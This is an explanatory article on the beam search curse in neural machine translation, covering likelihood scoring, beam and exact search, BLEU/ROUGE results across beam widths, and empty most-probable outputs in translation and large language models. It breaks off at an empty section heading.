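# The beam search curse: how searching harder for likely text made machine translation worse

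## How a translation model scores and searches for text

The beam search curse is a failure of neural machine translation in which a system's translations get worse when it searches harder for the text to which its model gives the highest probability. Researchers reported it from about 2016 onward. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found its most extreme form, in which the most probable translation of a sentence was often an empty one.

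A neural translation system has two parts. The model, a neural network, assigns a probability to any candidate translation of a source sentence. The search procedure looks for a candidate with a high probability. Systems that summarize documents usually have the same design, with a document in place of the source sentence. Either part can cause bad output, and much of the argument over the curse is about which one is responsible.

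### Scoring a translation

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a Google system described in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) split "feud" into "fe" and "ud". The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, commonly 8,000 to 32,000. It also includes an end token, which stands for no text and marks where an output stops. The model has to give the end token a probability at every position, as it does every other token. An output containing only the end token is empty.

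The network never computes the probability of a whole translation in one go. It computes the probability of the next token, given the source sentence and the tokens already written, and the chain rule of probability turns these pieces into a score for the whole. For a source x and an output y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the last of them the end token:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

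This sum is the output's log-likelihood. Suppose the model translates "The green witch arrived" into Spanish as "Llegó la bruja verde", giving the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the end token 0.95. The product of these probabilities is about 0.31. The sum of their natural logarithms is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 0.11 − 0.05, or about −1.18. Programs use the sum because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

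Every term is negative because the network never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so each added token lowers the score. The five tokens above contribute five negative terms, while the empty output has only one, the log-probability of stopping immediately.

Engineers train the model by maximum likelihood. They collect many pairs of source sentences and human translations, called references, and adjust the network to make the references as probable as possible given their sources. Jurafsky and Martin cite one such collection, a United Nations corpus of about 10 million sentences in six languages. At each position, the training loss is the negative log-probability of the reference's next token. The network predicts that token from the reference's own earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. Training therefore consists of next-token predictions along good translations.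 It never requires the model to rank one complete translation above another, although the search will use the model to do that.

### Beam search

The obvious output to look for is the mode, the one with the highest probability, but there are far too many candidates to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are 32,000²⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or roughly 10⁹⁰, and Stahlberg and Byrne point out that this is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes a partial shortcut that older statistical translation systems had. If two partial translations ended in the same few words, and the model used only those words to score what came next, the program could safely drop the worse one. A neural model uses all the preceding words, so two partial translations that end the same way but begin differently may score differently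 on the same continuation.

Practical systems settle for an approximation. Beam search builds outputs from left to right and keeps a fixed number k of partial outputs, the beam width. It begins with a single empty string and repeats these steps:

1. Extend each unfinished partial output with every token in the vocabulary.
2. Score each extension by adding the new token's log-probability to the running total.
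3. Keep the k candidates with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Stop if the stopping rule allows it, and otherwise go back to the first step.

For a 20-token output, a width of 10 and a vocabulary of 32,000, this means scoring about six million extensions instead of 10⁹⁰ strings. Jurafsky and Martin say that translation usually uses widths of 5 to 10. A width of 1 is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices.

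Stopping rules vary. In the version that Stahlberg and Byrne use, a finished output stays in the beam without growing, and the search stops when the highest-scoring item in the beam is finished. This is sensible because every other item already scores lower, and its score can only fall as it grows. Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017), in *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, describe another rule, in which each finished output leaves the beam, the width shrinks by one, and the search ends when the width reaches zero. Their program then picks the finished output with the best log-probability per word rather than the best total. Two papers that report "width 10" may therefore have used somewhat different procedures.

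A small example shows how a wider beam can find a more likely output. Suppose that outputs have two tokens, after which the end token is certain. The first token is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4, and something else with probability 0.1. After A, the most likely second token has probability 0.4, so the best output beginning with A has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. After B, the most likely second token has probability 0.9, so the best output beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy search picks A at the first step and returns the output with probability 0.20. Beam search with width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, compares their continuations at the second, and returns the output with probability 0.36. This output is also the mode, since all other outputs beginning with B have a combined probability of 0.04, and those beginning with neither A nor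 B have a combined probability of 0.1.

Stahlberg notes, though, that widening the beam does not guarantee a higher score. Suppose instead that A's best continuation has probability 0.3 (total 0.15), B has two continuations with probability 0.45 each (total 0.18 each), and the outputs are one token longer. Greedy search still follows the path through A, and if the last token on that path has probability 0.9, it returns an output with probability 0.135. At width 2, B's two continuations fill the beam and push A out. If no token that follows them has a probability above 0.1, the wider search returns an output with probability at most 0.018. This can happen for individual sentences, but on average wider beams find more probable outputs.

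### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the search misses the mode, as greedy search did in the first example. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. A model error can be shown without any search, by scoring two translations when we know which is better.

Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* that frequent search errors would call for a better search algorithm, and rare ones for work on the model. To find out how often search was at fault, they took the list of best candidates found by one system and used a second system's model to select from it. If the selected translations were better than those the second system had found itself, its search had been missing translations that its model would have scored highly.

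A human reference allows a similar check on a single sentence. If the model gives the reference a higher probability than the system's output, the search has certainly missed the mode. If the reference is the better translation but the model gives it a lower probability than the output, the model has made an error. A search error and a model error can occur in the same sentence, and one can offset the other. When the mode is a bad translation, a search that misses it may return a better one, and fixing the search then makes the output worse.

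### BLEU and ROUGE

Human raters judge translation quality most accurately, but they are slow and expensive, so most experiments on beam width use automatic scores.

BLEU, the usual metric for translation, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. With the reference "the green witch arrived", the output "the witch arrived" matches on all three of its words and on one of its two word pairs ("witch arrived"), but not on its only three-word sequence. BLEU pools such counts over a whole test set for sequences of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and lowers the result if the outputs are too short overall. Without this brevity penalty, a system could do well on single-word matches by writing only "the". Papers usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

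ROUGE is the counterpart for summaries. Lin (2004) introduced it as a family of measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs shared by a machine's summary and summaries written by people. The "recall-oriented" in its full name suggests that it originally emphasized how much of the human summary appears in the machine's summary.

Both scores are crude. A good translation can use different words from the reference, which lowers its BLEU score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports three machine translations from the ancient Greek of the physician Galen that had near-perfect human ratings, between 95.7 and 97.9, but BLEU scores of only 9 to 18, partly because the passages had few reference translations to match against. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU agreed with human rankings hardly better than chance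 for translation from Spanish into Esperanto, and moderately well in the other direction. Newer metrics, which are themselves neural networks, did better in that comparison, but they can also miss large drops in quality. In the Galen study, one of them, COMET, fell by less than 5% where human ratings fell by 56.7 points. For summaries, *References Matter* (2025) found weak or no correlation between automatic metrics and human judgments of individual texts.

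These results are a reason to distrust small differences in score more than a reason to discard the scores. Jurafsky and Martin advise against using overlap scores to compare very different kinds of system, and consider them most appropriate for judging changes to a single system. Changing the beam width is such a change, because the model and the test set stay the same and only the search differs. A gap of a few tenths of a BLEU point between two widths is still weak evidence, but a drop of many points, with outputs visibly shorter than the references, is much harder to attribute to the metric.

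### Why engineers expected wider beams to help

The expectation came from experience with statistical translation, the approach that neural networks replaced, where engineers also used a beam to limit the search. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) write that a larger beam there typically gave higher model scores and better translations, with diminishing returns. Engineers could therefore expect that widening the beam might waste computing time but would not make translations worse.

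Freitag and Al-Onaizan wrote in 2017 that the quality of neural translation could rise with beam width until it reached a saturation point, but that wider beams made the search slower. Their German–English system scored 25.5 BLEU with greedy search, 27.3 at width 5 and 27.6 at width 14. On one Chinese–English test set, the corresponding scores were 27.3, 34.4 and 35.3. They also tried a search with no fixed width, which discarded only candidates whose scores had fallen far behind. On German–English it expanded about 28 candidates per step on average and again scored 27.6. However, their program chose among finished outputs by log-probability per word, which removes much of the advantage that short outputs have. Koehn and Knowles tested wider beams in the same year and saw quality fall.

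The expectation that a wider beam will improve translation rests on two claims. The first, that a wider beam finds outputs with higher likelihood, holds on average in both neural and statistical systems. The second, that outputs with higher likelihood are better translations, is an assumption about the model. It may hold for the candidates a narrow beam finds but fail for those only a wide beam reaches.

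### Likelihood as a proxy

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they really want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. For example, *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) relays a 2021 argument that the BLEU score had pushed developers to build systems that do well on BLEU, along with the advice "Do not use BLEU". Overoptimization is the point where further gains on the proxy come at the expense of the real goal. Likelihood can be seen as a proxy for translation quality. Training raises the probability of human translations, so a probable output should resemble what a good translator would write, and a program can compute that probability without a translator.

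## How output quality changes as the beam widens

In most experiments since 2016, translation scores peaked at a beam width between 3 and 30 and then fell as the beam widened further, in a few cases almost to zero. If likelihood were a reliable proxy for translation quality, scores would have risen and then leveled off. Many practical systems adjust likelihood for length before they choose an output, which changes the results considerably, so the problem is clearest in searches that rank outputs by plain likelihood.

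### The first reports

*Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) gave one of the earliest detailed accounts. Sountsov and Sarawagi had built a system that suggested chat replies, and they noticed that it favored short ones, more strongly with a wider beam. To study this, they trained models on film and television subtitles and on Reddit comments, then had each model predict the reply a person had actually given. The search was limited to the 100,000 most common replies, so each prediction was either right or wrong. They tried beam widths from 1 to 15. When the true reply was short, wider beams produced more correct predictions. When it was longer than four tokens, accuracy fell as the beam widened beyond 1 on the Reddit data and beyond 5 on the subtitles.

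The search rarely caused the wrong predictions at width 15. In more than 98% of them, the model assigned the true reply a lower probability than the reply the search returned, so a wider beam could have corrected fewer than 2%. Some of the "wrong" predictions may have been good replies, however, because in chat many replies suit the same remark.

Sountsov and Sarawagi pointed to an earlier graph by Ranzato and colleagues in which translation BLEU fell by 0.5 between beam widths 3 and 10, a drop small enough to be noise. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) then reported a drop too large to be noise in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*. They trained a Chinese–English system on 1.25 million sentence pairs and tested it at three widths on sentences whose references averaged 27.0 words. At width 10, it scored 35.46 BLEU and its outputs averaged 29.9 words. At width 100, it scored 25.80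 and its outputs averaged 17.9 words. At width 1000, it scored 1.38 and its outputs averaged 4.6 words.

Tu and colleagues also calculated what the system would have scored on their test sets if it had always chosen the candidate that best matched the reference. It would have scored 34.27 at width 10 and 40.20 at width 100. The candidates it actually chose scored 30.65 at width 10 and, even after a correction for length, 27.97 at width 100. The wider search had therefore found better translations, but the system ranked worse ones above them.

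Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) reported a much milder version of the same pattern for English–German translation in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*. They trained each model design four times to see how much scores varied by chance. Average BLEU was 20.66 at width 1, 21.55 at width 3, 21.60 at width 5, 21.57 at width 10, 21.47 at width 25 and 21.10 at width 100. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.3, so the differences among widths 3 to 25 mean little, and the fall of 0.5 from width 5 to width 100 would be weak evidence on its own.

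It is unclear why one system lost ten points at width 100 while the other lost half a point. The two differed in language pair, amount of training data (4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German), and whether the vocabulary consisted of whole words or pieces of words. They may also have used different stopping rules. Any of these differences could have contributed.

### A general problem with a name

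In 2017, Koehn and Knowles varied the beam width on eight language pairs, using translation systems that the University of Edinburgh had built for a 2016 evaluation campaign. In almost every case, quality peaked and then declined as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to around 30 for English–Romanian. They identified shorter translations under wider beams as the main cause, and found that correcting for length reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

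Yang, Huang and Ma gave the problem its name a year later in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018). They observed that statistical systems benefited from beams of 100 to 500, while Google's and Facebook's neural systems used widths of 3 and 5. In their own Chinese–English system, BLEU declined gradually beyond width 3.

They also looked at how the outputs became shorter and found two effects. First, as the beam widened, the search completed its first, second and third candidates at earlier positions, because a search that keeps more candidates is more likely to keep one that has just ended. Second, among the 242 candidates that a search of width 80 completed for a single source sentence, the shorter ones had clearly higher likelihoods. A wider beam thus adds short candidates to the list, and ranking by likelihood then favors the shortest of them.

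### From width 10 to width 1000

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) measured the decline at much wider beams than most studies. Their Russian–English system had about a million training sentences. The table gives its results without length correction. METEOR is another score based on overlap with a reference, and the length ratio is output length divided by reference length.

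| Beam width | BLEU | METEOR | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 0.86 |
| 75 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 28.8 | 0.81 |
| 1000 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 0.31 |

At width 1000, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. A rough calculation shows that the whole loss in BLEU came from missing text rather than worse word choice. When the length ratio r is below 1, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 1/r), which is about 0.89 for the ratio of 0.90 at width 10 and about 0.11 for the ratio of 0.31 at width 1000. Without the penalty, the score would have been about 28 at width 10 and about 34 at width 1000, so the few words the system still produced matched the references somewhat better than before.

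METEOR scores also fell by more than half, which counts against the idea that the curse is an artifact of BLEU's brevity penalty. A simpler reason to doubt that idea, given by Yang and colleagues, is that an output only three quarters as long as the reference must have left out something that needed translating.

Murray and Chiang's other systems show how much the size of the effect varies:

- German–English, with the most training data, went from 29.6 BLEU at width 10 to 28.2 at width 75.
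- French–English, with a small training set of translated talks, went from 30.0 at width 10 to 25.4 at width 100 and 19.4 at width 200, while its length ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.64.
- English–French, with the same small training set, went from 25.8 at width 10 up to 26.1 at widths 50 and 100, and only then down to 24.3 at width 200.

English–French is an exception. At width 10 its outputs were slightly longer than the references, with a length ratio of 1.03, so widening the beam at first brought them closer to the right length. METEOR still fell, from 47.8 to 44.2. Murray and Chiang expected models with less training data to suffer more. The French–English result fits that, but the English–French result shows that the amount of data alone does not determine how much quality declines.

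Sentence length mattered as well. The Russian–English system still scored well at width 1000 on sentences with short references, but its score collapsed once the calculation included longer sentences. Sountsov and Sarawagi had found the same difference between short and long chat replies.

These systems used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time. The problem persisted in the Transformer, a 2017 design that soon replaced them. In Stahlberg's 2019 survey, a Transformer translated best at width 10, and quality declined steadily at larger widths as its outputs grew too short. Stahlberg noted that engineers have to retune the width for each new training technique, network design and language pair, and likened using a narrow beam to cure short outputs to "fighting fire with fire".

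### Summaries and image captions

*Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) tests the same range of widths on translation, summarization and photograph captioning. The summarization data, Gigaword, pairs sentences from news articles with their headlines. The captions come from MSCOCO. The table shows the paper's scores for ordinary beam search, with the best in each row in bold.

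| Task | Score | Width 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | BLEU | 25.27 | 26.00 | **26.11** | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English–French translation | BLEU | 40.15 | 40.77 | **40.83** | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarization (Gigaword) | ROUGE-1 | 33.56 | **34.22** | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captioning (MSCOCO) | BLEU | 29.66 | **32.36** | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

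All four rows peak at width 3 or 5 and then decline, but the summarization loss is small. ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, fell from 34.22 to 33.23, or about 3%. English–French translation fell from 40.83 to 35.03, about 14%, and English–German fell about 18%. BLEU and ROUGE are different scales, so these percentages are only loosely comparable, but a reader of the summaries might not have noticed a change. The captions had gone through most of their decline by width 25, and at width 250 they still scored slightly above greedy search, which neither translation system did.

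Gigaword may be an easy case because headlines are short. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, tested a harder one, XSum, in which the system reads a whole news article and writes a brief summary. They used BART, a large network already trained on general text, and tried widths up to 320 without a length correction. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, peaked at 36.6 at width 10. It fell slowly to 35.7 at width 80 and 34.3 at width 160, then sharply to 28.1 at width 320.

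Wider beams therefore harm summarization too, but on this evidence it takes a much wider beam to do serious damage. In the same study, an English–French translation system's score fell from 40.8 BLEU at widths 3 and 4 to 38.7 at width 80, 32.2 at width 160 and 11.8 at width 320. The system was trained on 36 million sentence pairs, so a large training set did not prevent the decline.

Shaham and Levy also tested a German–English system that wrote one character at a time. It scored 33.6 at its best, 27.4 at width 40, 18.1 at width 80 and 5.3 at width 160. An output has many more characters than words, and each character adds a negative term to the output's log-likelihood, so short outputs may have a larger advantage in this system. The character system also had far less training data, about 172,000 sentence pairs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from its smaller units.

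### Which sentences get worse

A falling average could mean that most translations get a little worse or that a few get much worse. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, He, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared widths 5 and 100 sentence by sentence, using Transformers that translated between English and German. Over the whole test set, widening the beam from 5 to 100 lowered BLEU from 28.9 to 27.4 for the larger English–German model and from 33.8 to 33.2 for the larger German–English model. The smaller German–English model stayed at 33.5.

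Of the 3,004 English–German test sentences, 530 scored lower at width 100, 506 scored higher and 1,968 scored the same. The German–English figures were 513, 515 and 1,976. In each direction, only about one sentence in six got worse, and about as many got better. He and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of sentences had problems, but that figure also includes sentences where a search of width 5 missed the most probable output, whether or not the translation was worse.

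Average BLEU still fell because the losses were larger than the gains. For most sentences, the wider beam found an output that was only slightly more probable, and BLEU was about as likely to rise as to fall. The decline came from a small group of sentences with large gains in likelihood, where BLEU usually dropped. He and colleagues suggest that a system might learn to recognize these sentences and use a narrow beam for them alone.

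The wider beam made a larger share of translations worse on unfamiliar material. On 1,267 sentences from a medical collection, a field the models had not trained on, it made 486 English–German translations worse and 347 better, and 346 German–English translations worse and 275 better. He and colleagues regard these results as consistent with the main test, but the 38% of English–German translations that got worse is more than double the share on news. The one-in-six figure therefore applies to text that resembles the training data, and it may understate the problem elsewhere.

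Better training did not solve the problem either. He and colleagues saved the larger model at 30 points during training and found no strong relation between its accuracy at predicting tokens and the BLEU it lost at width 100. As in the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the best candidate in a wide beam was better than the best in a narrow one. This advantage grew with the model's accuracy, but ranking by likelihood did not pick out the better translations.

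They also scored the human references, and found that the models usually gave a reference a lower probability than the output of a width-5 search. In one example, the model had trained on the sentence and had learned its training data so closely that it predicted about 95% of the tokens correctly. Its output differed from the reference only in having "of the countries concerned" instead of "in the countries concerned". The reference had a log-probability of −6.94 and the output −2.41, which makes the output about 90 times as probable, though few readers would care which preposition the translator chose. Likelihood can differ by a large factor between translations of practically equal quality, so a gain in likelihood may be very weak evidence that a translation has improved.

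### Translation by large language models

All of these systems were built only to translate. Many newer translators are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text and are then trained further on translations. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) checked which of Koehn and Knowles's six challenges still applied. To test beam search, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on German–English translation and compared a beam width of 5 with sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. Beam search scored 41.6 BLEU, and the best sampling setting, which strongly favored probable tokens, scored 39.2. The gap was much smaller on COMET, a neural metric, where beam search scored 83.9 and sampling 83.5.

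Pang and colleagues suggest that the beam search curse may not apply to language models. Their experiment cannot show this because they used only a beam width of 5, at which the older systems would also have produced good results.

Later work has the same gap. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compares beam search at width 5 with sampling on several translation directions. Beam search gave consistently better translations but was slower. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, also decoded at width 5. They treat the curse as a current problem and describe it as poor calibration, meaning that past a certain point, a more probable translation is no more likely to be good.

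In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on translation into 124 languages, using the language model Tower+ and NLLB-200, a large translation model of the older type. They went no wider because of the earlier findings about wide beams. The best width differed considerably between target languages, much as Koehn and Knowles had found, and a wider search found significantly more probable outputs in some kinds of language than in others. These tests can show where a wider beam helps, but they don't cover the widths at which most older systems began to lose much quality.

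Computing time is one likely reason why nobody in these studies tested wider beams. Pang and colleagues measured an average of 30 seconds per translation for their language model and 0.3 seconds for a conventional system, and a wide beam multiplies the work. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026), which uses a pretrained network called ByT5, running time grew almost in proportion to the width, while BLEU gained little beyond width 4. There is also little practical demand for wide beams, since translation services still mostly use widths of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). The older systems lost the most quality at widths of 100 and above, and it remains unclear whether the same would happen with a language model.

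## What exact search finds

Even a beam of width 1000 can miss a model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search method that finds this output for a neural translation model without restricting which outputs it may consider. By their account, nobody had been able to count a translation model's search errors exactly before.

### How the search works

Each added token lowers the score, so a partial output that scores below some complete output cannot be the start of the mode. The program can discard all its continuations without scoring them.

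The search is depth-first, which means that it follows one partial output for as long as it might lead to the mode, then backs up and tries the next. The program of Stahlberg and Byrne works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and record its output and log-likelihood. This score is the first bound, the score that any better output has to beat.
2. Starting from the empty string, extend the current partial output with each token in the vocabulary, trying the end token first.
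3. If an extension scores below the bound, discard it and everything that could follow it.
4. If an extension ends with the end token and beats the bound, record it as the best output so far and raise the bound to its score.
5. If an extension is unfinished and still above the bound, extend it in the same way before trying the next token.
6. When no extensions remain, the recorded output is the mode.

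The program tries the end token first because even a bad complete output can raise the bound early, and a higher bound lets the program discard more. The order affects only the speed, since the search finds the same highest score whichever token it tries first.

Suppose beam search returns a translation with probability 0.0001. The program then tries the end token and finds that the empty output has probability 0.0004, so the bound rises to 0.0004. Next it tries a first word with probability 0.2, which is above the bound, so it looks at what could follow. With one choice of second word, the probability falls to 0.05, and the program continues. With another, it falls to 0.0003, which is below the bound, so the program drops every translation that begins with those two words. If the search finishes without finding a complete output above 0.0004, it has proved that the empty output is the mode.

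### Why the search finishes

The number of possible translations is enormous, but very few partial outputs can stay above the bound. *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis (Yoshida, 2023), gives the example of a search that has found a complete translation with probability 1/5000. The probabilities of all partial outputs of a given length add up to at most 1, so no more than 5,000 of them can have a probability of 1/5000 or higher. For lengths up to 20 tokens, the program therefore has to extend at most 100,000 partial outputs, compared with about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

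This argument doesn't limit how long outputs can get, because a model could in principle keep adding tokens that are each almost certain, and the output's total probability would hardly fall. Stahlberg and Byrne claim only that the search often finishes in practice.

Later measurements support them. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar's *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) counted how many times exact search had to run the network for each sentence. It used four Transformers, two translating between English and German and two translating Finnish and Lithuanian into English. About half of the sentences needed no more than 1,000 runs. Some needed around 100,000, and none reached 1 million. Longer sentences needed more runs, as did sentences that human translators had translated in very different ways.

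Exact search can thus be cheaper than a very wide beam. For a 20-token output, beam search at width 500 runs the network about 10,000 times, and it still missed the mode for more than 20% of the sentences in every language pair that Stahlberg and colleagues tested. (In grammar correction, where a sentence has few acceptable corrections, they saw no search errors at widths above 10.)

Beam search can miss a more probable output because it compares partial outputs only with others of the same length, which Stahlberg and Byrne identify as one of the main sources of its errors. The empty output is complete after the first step, so it must rank among the k best first tokens to stay in a beam of width k. If its probability is 1/3000 and ten other first tokens are more probable, a beam of width 10 drops it, even though the best translation left twenty steps later may have a probability of only 1/15,000.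 A wider beam can keep it, which is why 37.3% of the outputs in Murray and Chiang's experiment at width 1000 were empty.

Yoshida points out that a trivial change would fix these errors. At each step, beam search already computes the probability of ending every partial output it holds. A program could record all of these complete outputs without computing any more probabilities, then return the best one. Even greedy search would then find the empty output whenever it was the most probable one. Engineers don't make this change because it would make the translations worse, which suggests that they were never trying to find the most probable output.

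### Results for English–German translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on a Transformer of standard size, using all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to an empty translation. A beam of width 10 produced the best translations in the table but missed the most probable output for most sentences. A beam of width 100 took ten times as long and still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of the sentences.

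These figures help explain why quality first rises and then falls as the beam widens. Neither greedy search nor beam search with width 10 returned any empty outputs, so both missed the mode on the 51.8% of sentences where it was empty. Errors where the mode contained some text fell from 21.8% of all sentences with greedy search to 5.9% at width 10, and BLEU rose by a point. About nine in ten of the search errors left at width 10 were on sentences with an empty mode, where correcting the error means deleting the translation.

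The paper also lists a length ratio of 0.06 for exact search, meaning the outputs were 6% as long as the references. That figure cannot be right if the BLEU score is 2.1, because BLEU's brevity penalty would reduce even a perfect score to practically zero at that length. A score of 2.1 requires outputs at least a fifth as long as the references. The error doesn't affect the count of empty modes.

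The model's most likely translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens, and beam search made more errors on long sentences than on short ones. In the wide-beam experiments, too, quality fell most for sentences with long references.

The problem occurred in more than one network design. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the test on three systems from Cambridge's entry in a 2018 translation competition: a recurrent network, a convolutional network called SliceNet, and a larger Transformer.

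| Model | BLEU at width 10 | Search errors at width 10 | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 28.6 | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| SliceNet | 28.8 | 46.0% | 41.2% |
| Standard Transformer | 30.3 | 57.7% | 51.8% |
| Larger Transformer | 31.7 | 32.1% | 25.8% |

The models that translated better did not always have fewer empty modes. The larger Transformer was the best translator and had half as many empty modes as the standard one, but the recurrent network and SliceNet also had fewer than the standard Transformer, despite translating less well. The competition systems had also been highly optimized, so size may not explain the larger Transformer's lower count. Even the best of the four models had an empty mode for a quarter of the sentences.

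Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", and call this highly unsatisfactory. If a system works only because its search makes helpful errors, engineers have no reason to expect that a better search will improve it.

### Exact search with the length held fixed

Stahlberg and Byrne tried requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence. Many outputs were then only a little longer than the minimum, at between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. The empty string was therefore the extreme case of a general bias toward short outputs, and forbidding it alone would still leave translations that are too short.

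They then fixed the length completely. Exact search had to find the most probable translation with the same length as the width-10 output in one run and the human reference in another.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the width-10 output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 | 0.74 |

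At a given length, the most probable translation was as good as the one beam search found. Likelihood failed when the search used it to choose between lengths. Given the correct length, exact search even beat beam search by 0.9 points, although a working system could not copy this because it has no reference to take the length from. (Exact search also returns outputs of about the right length if it divides each score by the number of tokens, though it still falls slightly short of plain beam search.)

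These runs cover only 48.3% of the test set. Exact search is much slower when the length is fixed, because a long translation has a far lower probability than an empty one, and with that lower bound the search can rule out far fewer partial outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne dropped any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. The remaining sentences were easier than average. Beam search scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set, and exact search with no length limit scored 27.2 instead of 2.1. The result is good evidence that likelihood ranks translations of equal length sensibly for manageable sentences, but weaker evidence for long ones, where the most likely output was nearly always empty.

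### Larger language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extended exact search to general language models in *MAP's not dead yet*, which applied it to five models. (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", another name for choosing the mode.) The smallest two were a Chinese–English translator from the MarianMT family and a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The other three, with 7 billion parameters each, were the general language model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco, that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations.

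Memory was the main obstacle. To generate text efficiently, a Transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token. A depth-first search may have to return to any earlier point, and keeping a full copy of the stored results at each one takes memory that grows with the square of the text's length. With the LLaMA models, the search often went hundreds of tokens deep. Yoshida and colleagues noticed that most partial outputs had only one continuation worth exploring, so the program rarely needed those copies. Their version saves only the newest token's results at each point and rebuilds the full set when it has to explore a second continuation, which let them run the search on a single graphics processor.

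They tested the translator on 2,002 sentences, the story model on 1,571 stories and the three large models on 1,000 written instructions. The last column, from Yoshida, gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the empty output.

| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translator | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | about 1 in 2,000 |
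| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | about 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | about 1 in 400,000 |

The translator's figure is close to the 51.8% that Stahlberg and Byrne had found with a different model and language pair. LLaMA-7B did worse than either, despite being many times larger. But an empty output is not always a mistake for LLaMA-7B, because it learned from web pages, where a text may simply stop, and had not been trained to answer instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, whose training examples contained full answers, an empty reply is clearly wrong.

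Fine-tuning made empty outputs much less probable and reduced the number of empty modes, but did not eliminate them. Guanaco gave the empty output an average probability of about 1 in 400,000, so a user who sampled its answers would almost never see an empty one. Yet the empty output was still the most probable answer for 77 of the 1,000 instructions.

As in the earlier work, empty modes were more common when the input or the expected answer was long. The probability of an empty output did not rise with length, and for the translator it fell slightly as the source sentences grew longer. But the probability of each individual translation fell much faster, so the empty output was more often the most probable one.

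For the instruction models, the number of good answers an instruction allowed mattered more. When asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, Alpaca had a mode of 151 tokens that quoted the opening of the preamble correctly. When asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, it had an empty mode. A good paragraph could well be shorter than 151 tokens, but it could be written in a great many ways, while the Declaration has only one correct wording. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single short answer, such as the name of Google's email service.

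### Bad modes that are not empty

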